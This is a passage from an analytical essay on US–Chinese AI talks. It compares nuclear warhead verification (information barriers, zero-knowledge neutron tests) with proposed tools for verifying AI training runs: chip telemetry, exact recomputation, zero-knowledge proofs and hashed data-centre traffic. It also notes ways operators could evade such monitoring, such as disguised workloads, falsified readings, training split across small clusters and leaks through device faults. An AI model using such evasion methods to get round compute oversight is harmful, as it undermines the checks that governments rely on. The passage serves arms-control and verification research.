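The people Lim and Kok interviewed disagree about how much the talks depend on trust. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, regards the New York meeting as a success because the two sides agreed to keep talking, but he expects substance only after they have built mutual trust. Later meetings could then cover distillation and the use of AI in weapons. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks the channel doesn't need such trust, as long as both countries admit they are vulnerable to the same dangers. The channel could become the first US–Chinese mechanism specifically for AI crises.

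The 1963 hotline supports Sun on the narrow point that rivals who distrust each other can set up such a channel. Chen relies on the part of the theory with the weakest evidence in hoping that talks will build trust and that trust will then lead to agreements on harder subjects.

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a research institute in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders. So far, though, the agreements have come from their meetings. When Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue in May, they had already arranged a trade truce and relations were improving. The Hugging Face break-in happened two months later, so it could not have prompted that decision. The break-in may have helped bring about the incident channel, which Bessent proposed in September, but neither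 government has linked the two in its statements on the agreement.

Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore considers the channel a CBM that both countries can easily manage, but doubts that they will use it effectively. He expects little change in the competition between them, because companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator quoted by Yuyuan Tantian, expects the US federal government to move slowly and suggests that his state could start building trust and common procedures with China. California can regulate many of the main American developers but cannot negotiate limits on weapons.

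Abiri welcomes the channel but points out that it is useful only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments' next talks to cover what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, and he sees American policy as an obstacle. Bessent's agenda for November does include exchanging methods for testing models before release. That exchange would show each side how carefully the other says it tests, but it would not give either side access to the other's models or commit anyone to delay releasing a model that failed.

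## Showing compliance without revealing secrets

For about three decades, researchers have looked for ways to check a nuclear warhead without learning how it works. The US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties mainly limited missiles, bombers and launchers. A treaty that required states to dismantle warheads would need a way to tell a real warhead in a sealed container from a dummy, but the obvious measurements would reveal the warhead's shape and materials. As Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) note in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, no state has yet tried to prove to another, under an arms control agreement, that it has dismantled a nuclear weapon.

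The standard solution is an information barrier. A detector measures the object in detail, but a computer compares the readings with agreed limits and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The host needs to know that the device does not store or transmit anything else, and the inspector needs to know that the green light comes from a real measurement. The device usually stays with the host between inspections, which gives the host a chance to tamper with it.

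### The Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002

The United States, Russia and the IAEA spent six years designing such barriers for plutonium and highly enriched uranium from weapons. The two countries were to place this material under permanent IAEA monitoring while it was still in secret shapes. In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, describes four levels of ambition. The parties chose the second, under which the IAEA would accept secret objects without trying to establish that they were warheads or parts of warheads. Going further would have raised greater security concerns and required an authentic warhead for comparison.

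The detectors checked that a container held plutonium, that the plutonium had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240 (as both countries' weapons do), and that its mass was above an agreed minimum. Inspectors would see only whether the container passed, so they could not tell a ratio of 12 from a ratio of 20.

The negotiators also had to decide how many containers to measure. They assumed that secretly removing about 1 per cent of the stock could matter strategically. In a store of 1,000 equal containers, that would be ten containers. Inspectors would have to measure about 260 containers, chosen at random, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten.

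According to the IAEA's *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), the three parties held 98 joint events. By November 2001 they had nearly agreed on a model agreement and largely settled the arrangements for one storage site each in the United States and Russia. In their final report, they found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from doing the work. But a separate US–Russian plutonium agreement had already drawn attention away from the project. George W. Bush's administration rejected the wider disarmament agenda that included it, and Vladimir Putin's government was less supportive than its predecessor. In 2002 the parties declared the project a success and left the United States and Russia to negotiate their own agreements with the IAEA, but the two countries never did.

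Shea had reason to judge the project favorably, and he acknowledges that significant practical issues remained. Even so, the episode casts some doubt on the view that shared procedures lead to treaties, because the governments did not use the results of the technical work even though it answered most of their questions.

### Matching a warhead without measuring it

If a test uses fixed limits, a host that knows them also knows how to cheat. For example, it could present just over the minimum mass of plutonium and keep the rest. Comparing each object with a genuine warhead, called the template, is stricter, but an ordinary comparison requires a detailed record of the template.

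In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed verifying nuclear warheads with an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. They developed the idea further in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

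A beam of neutrons passes through the object, and detectors behind it count the neutrons that get through. The raw counts would form a picture of the inside, like an X-ray, so the host secretly loads the detectors with the negative of that picture before the inspection. Suppose each of three detectors would count 1,200 neutrons with nothing in the way.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
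| Host's secret preload | 700 | 400 | 900 |
| Counts through a genuine warhead | 500 | 800 | 300 |
| **Total the inspector sees** | **1,200** | **1,200** | **1,200** |
| Counts through a fake with a lighter centre | 500 | 950 | 300 |
| **Total the inspector sees** | **1,200** | **1,350** | **1,200** |

A genuine warhead gives the same reading as an empty beam, so the inspector learns nothing about its design. Measured counts vary at random, by about 35 for a total of 1,200, but this scatter depends only on the total, not on how much of it came from the preload. The fake's extra 150 counts are about four times the scatter.

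The host could cheat by preparing a preload to match the fake (700, 250, 900). To prevent this, the host must supply two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the template and which on the test object. If the fake's preload is used on the template, the centre reads 1,050 and the host fails the test. A cheating host has a one in two chance of escaping detection in a single round and a one in 32 chance over five rounds. A failed test also reveals something about the weapon, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

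The original proposal rested on computer simulations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) reported a physical test in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, using steel and aluminium cubes in place of a warhead. Their seven detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they had no electronics to tamper with. The correct arrangement of cubes gave a flat reading of about 1,200 bubbles, and the detectors clearly exposed three false arrangements. The result for a fourth, with one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was marginal, since chance alone would produce such a result about once in 77 trials.

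Engel and Danagoulian then used slower neutrons, which particular isotopes absorb at particular energies, in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019). They hid the object's composition with a filter of undisclosed thickness in the beam. Kowitt and colleagues added a barrier made of about 500 ordinary electrical parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. The barrier counts neutrons only in two short periods after each pulse. Uranium-235 absorbs many of the neutrons that arrive in the first period and few of those that arrive in the second. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations.

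However, these were flat plates, and the team had no plutonium to test. It has not yet worked out how the two sides would certify the barrier, the detector, the cables and the neutron source. Every template method also requires an authentic template. Philippe and colleagues suggest taking one from a deployed missile of the inspector's choice, which a host might find harder to accept than the measurement.

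### What a training run gives away

Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nothing comparable exists for predicting whether an AI system will do harm. But training a large model leaves physical traces. Daley's test case is a US–Chinese agreement to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation and let the other side monitor it.

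A monitor would want to know how many advanced chips a site has, how they are connected, how much power they draw and what the operator's logs record about their use. Cloud companies already collect much of this for billing, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Suppose the threshold for a training run is 10^26 operations, the level at which American developers had to report runs until January 2025. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, 100,000 chips would reach it in about 29 days. To check whether a run crossed the threshold, the monitor needs to know the number of chips, how long they ran and their rate of useful work.

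The rate of useful work is also a commercial secret, because it shows how efficiently the company runs its chips. According to Daley, the data could also show how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites serve its security agencies, and a series of reports might reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments.

### Tools that researchers have tested

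Several experimental tools now exist. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. None of these readings contains the model or its data. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy across nine kinds of chip, but about 3 per cent of harmless jobs set off a false alarm. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised workloads. The method also requires protection against chip owners who falsify the readings.

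An auditor could instead repeat a sample of the work and compare the results. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and an operator could blame a mismatch on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of these differences are predictable if the auditor knows the type of chip, the software and settings, and how many requests the chip was handling at once. Cankaya reproduced the calculations of several Nvidia chips exactly on an ordinary processor, so the auditor would need no margin of error. This result applies to running a finished model, not to training one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) still found small differences between machines when recomputing parts of a model's further training.

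Zero-knowledge proofs would let the auditor check a calculation without seeing the model. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer first commits to a model by sending a cryptographic record that fixes its contents without revealing them. The auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well that model scores on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took under half a second. The method can verify what a finished model can do, but not how much computation went into it.

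Proving the training itself is much slower. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step for a small image-recognition network. The method in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) took about 17 seconds a step, but only for limited adjustments to an existing model. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours to prove.

These proofs and recalculations cover only work the developer has declared. They cannot rule out that the developer trained another model on other chips, so a treaty would also need an inventory of chips and some record of everything those chips did.

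### A design for rivals' data centres

The most detailed plan for such a record is still a proposal. Cankaya set it out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international agreement restricting AI training. The plan relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from data. Anyone with the data can recompute its hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data.

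1. Devices on the data centre's cables compute hashes of the traffic going in and out, and send only the hashes to the other country.
2. The company keeps the traffic itself.
3. The other country later picks some hashes at random, and the company has to feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own building.
4. Computers that each side trusts repeat the work separately and check whether it followed the rules.
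5. If they agree, they release a verdict and nothing else.

A company that altered its records would produce the wrong hashes, and one that deleted them would fail the challenge. The two countries would still need a procedure for mismatches, since a hardware fault and an attempt to cheat can look the same. A device could also be rigged to leak information through its faults, one bit at a time, so Cankaya suggests an agreed limit on how often faults may occur.

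### Daley's feedback loop

Even a perfect record of computation would not fully show what a model can do. If better methods halve the computation needed to train a model, a developer can train it and stay below the threshold. Models can also gain abilities by doing more computation when they answer, without a new training run. Developers can also spread training over many small sites. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) reports a simulation in which less than $4 billion of hardware, in clusters too small for regulators to track, could exceed 10^26 operations. Daley therefore treats a large run as a warning sign rather than a measure of capability.

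Daley's main argument is that the problems of monitoring make each other worse. A country that fears spying restricts access, which gives its rival more doubts about compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use those doubts to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI speeds up this cycle by making both monitoring and spying easier. The first country then has to consider what future systems might learn from records it hands over today.

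To slow the loop, Daley proposes a requirement called "filterability", which means that evidence of compliance should be separable from everything else, and that the inspected side should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. This goes further than asking inspectors to ignore what they see. Daley says it is still conjecture that anyone can achieve this against a hostile state. Harack (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms.

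The warhead research only partly fits Daley's account. Showing a green light instead of the measurements did create new doubts, but they were about the device. Researchers responded by building simpler devices that both sides could take apart, which revealed nothing more about the warhead. The loop is therefore not inevitable when the parties can demand more access to the equipment rather than to the warhead.

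The political part of the argument is harder to answer, because no experiment can settle how much doubt a government should accept. The Reagan administration made on-site measurement a condition of ratifying a test limit that both sides said they were already observing. Daley also assumes that both countries want warning of each other's progress. A country that expects an early lead to last would have little reason to join, however well the filter worked.

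### Joint testing as a confidence-building measure

The United States and China could test these tools together before agreeing on any limit. Such tests would themselves be a CBM and could produce error rates, common data formats and measurements of what each tool leaks. Daley cites the precedent of the Group of Scientific Experts, whose seismic trials later shaped the test ban's monitoring network. That process took two decades, so Daley wants short, repeated trials, which could begin as parallel national or unofficial exercises.

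Chinese and American teams could test exact recalculation on published models and older hardware, so neither side would have to expose a valuable model or suspect testers of copying one. Cankaya's tests used Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on American chips. Scientists in both countries already work on related problems. Several members of Liang's team are at Peking University, and Kowitt and colleagues cite a Chinese study that builds on the American warhead research.

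A trial on a small published model would not show that a tool works in a data centre with 100,000 chips, or against an owner determined to cheat. Testing for cheating also teaches people how to cheat, so Daley proposes a panel that both sides trust, which would publish its conclusions and the remaining uncertainty but keep sensitive methods secret. Its members would be hard to choose, but rival weapons laboratories cooperated in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988.

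Joint tests of AI tools would probably be more useful than another exchange of policy papers, because a treaty could reuse the results. They would help most if negotiators were stuck on how to check compliance with a limit. After 98 events, the Trilateral Initiative still lacked governments that wanted an agreement, and joint tests could end the same way.

### Who would trust the hardware?

The 500-part barrier works for a warhead because the inspector only needs to count neutrons. Checking a large AI model requires modern chips with billions of parts. A manufacturer can hide a flaw in these chips that is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Most advanced AI chips are also designed in America, so China would have reason to distrust any monitoring function built into them.

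Cankaya therefore advises each country to use its own computers and compare the results, rather than trying to build a chip that both trust. They would share only simple parts, such as glass fibres that split a beam of light, which both sides could examine under a microscope. But this arrangement needs guards, cameras and random inspections to make sure that nobody rewires it, and foreign inspectors would still have to enter the data centre, even if they never saw a model. Ansari argues that because no equipment is completely tamper-proof, the standard should be equipment that shows signs of tampering, as in IAEA inspections.

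Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty, such as meters inside chips that count operations, were the least developed. Estimates of the time required differ widely. One that Ansari cites is 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, or five and a half to eight years in all. Over that time, chip manufacturing may spread to more companies and countries, which would make it harder to require such meters everywhere.

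Cankaya wants equipment that countries could install in existing data centres within weeks or months. Some of the parts still need to be built and tested first, including a hard-wired filter that removes hidden messages from network traffic. An agreement reached before either approach is ready would have to rely mostly on power readings and billing records. These can reveal a large cluster of chips, but the billing records come from the companies under inspection or their suppliers.
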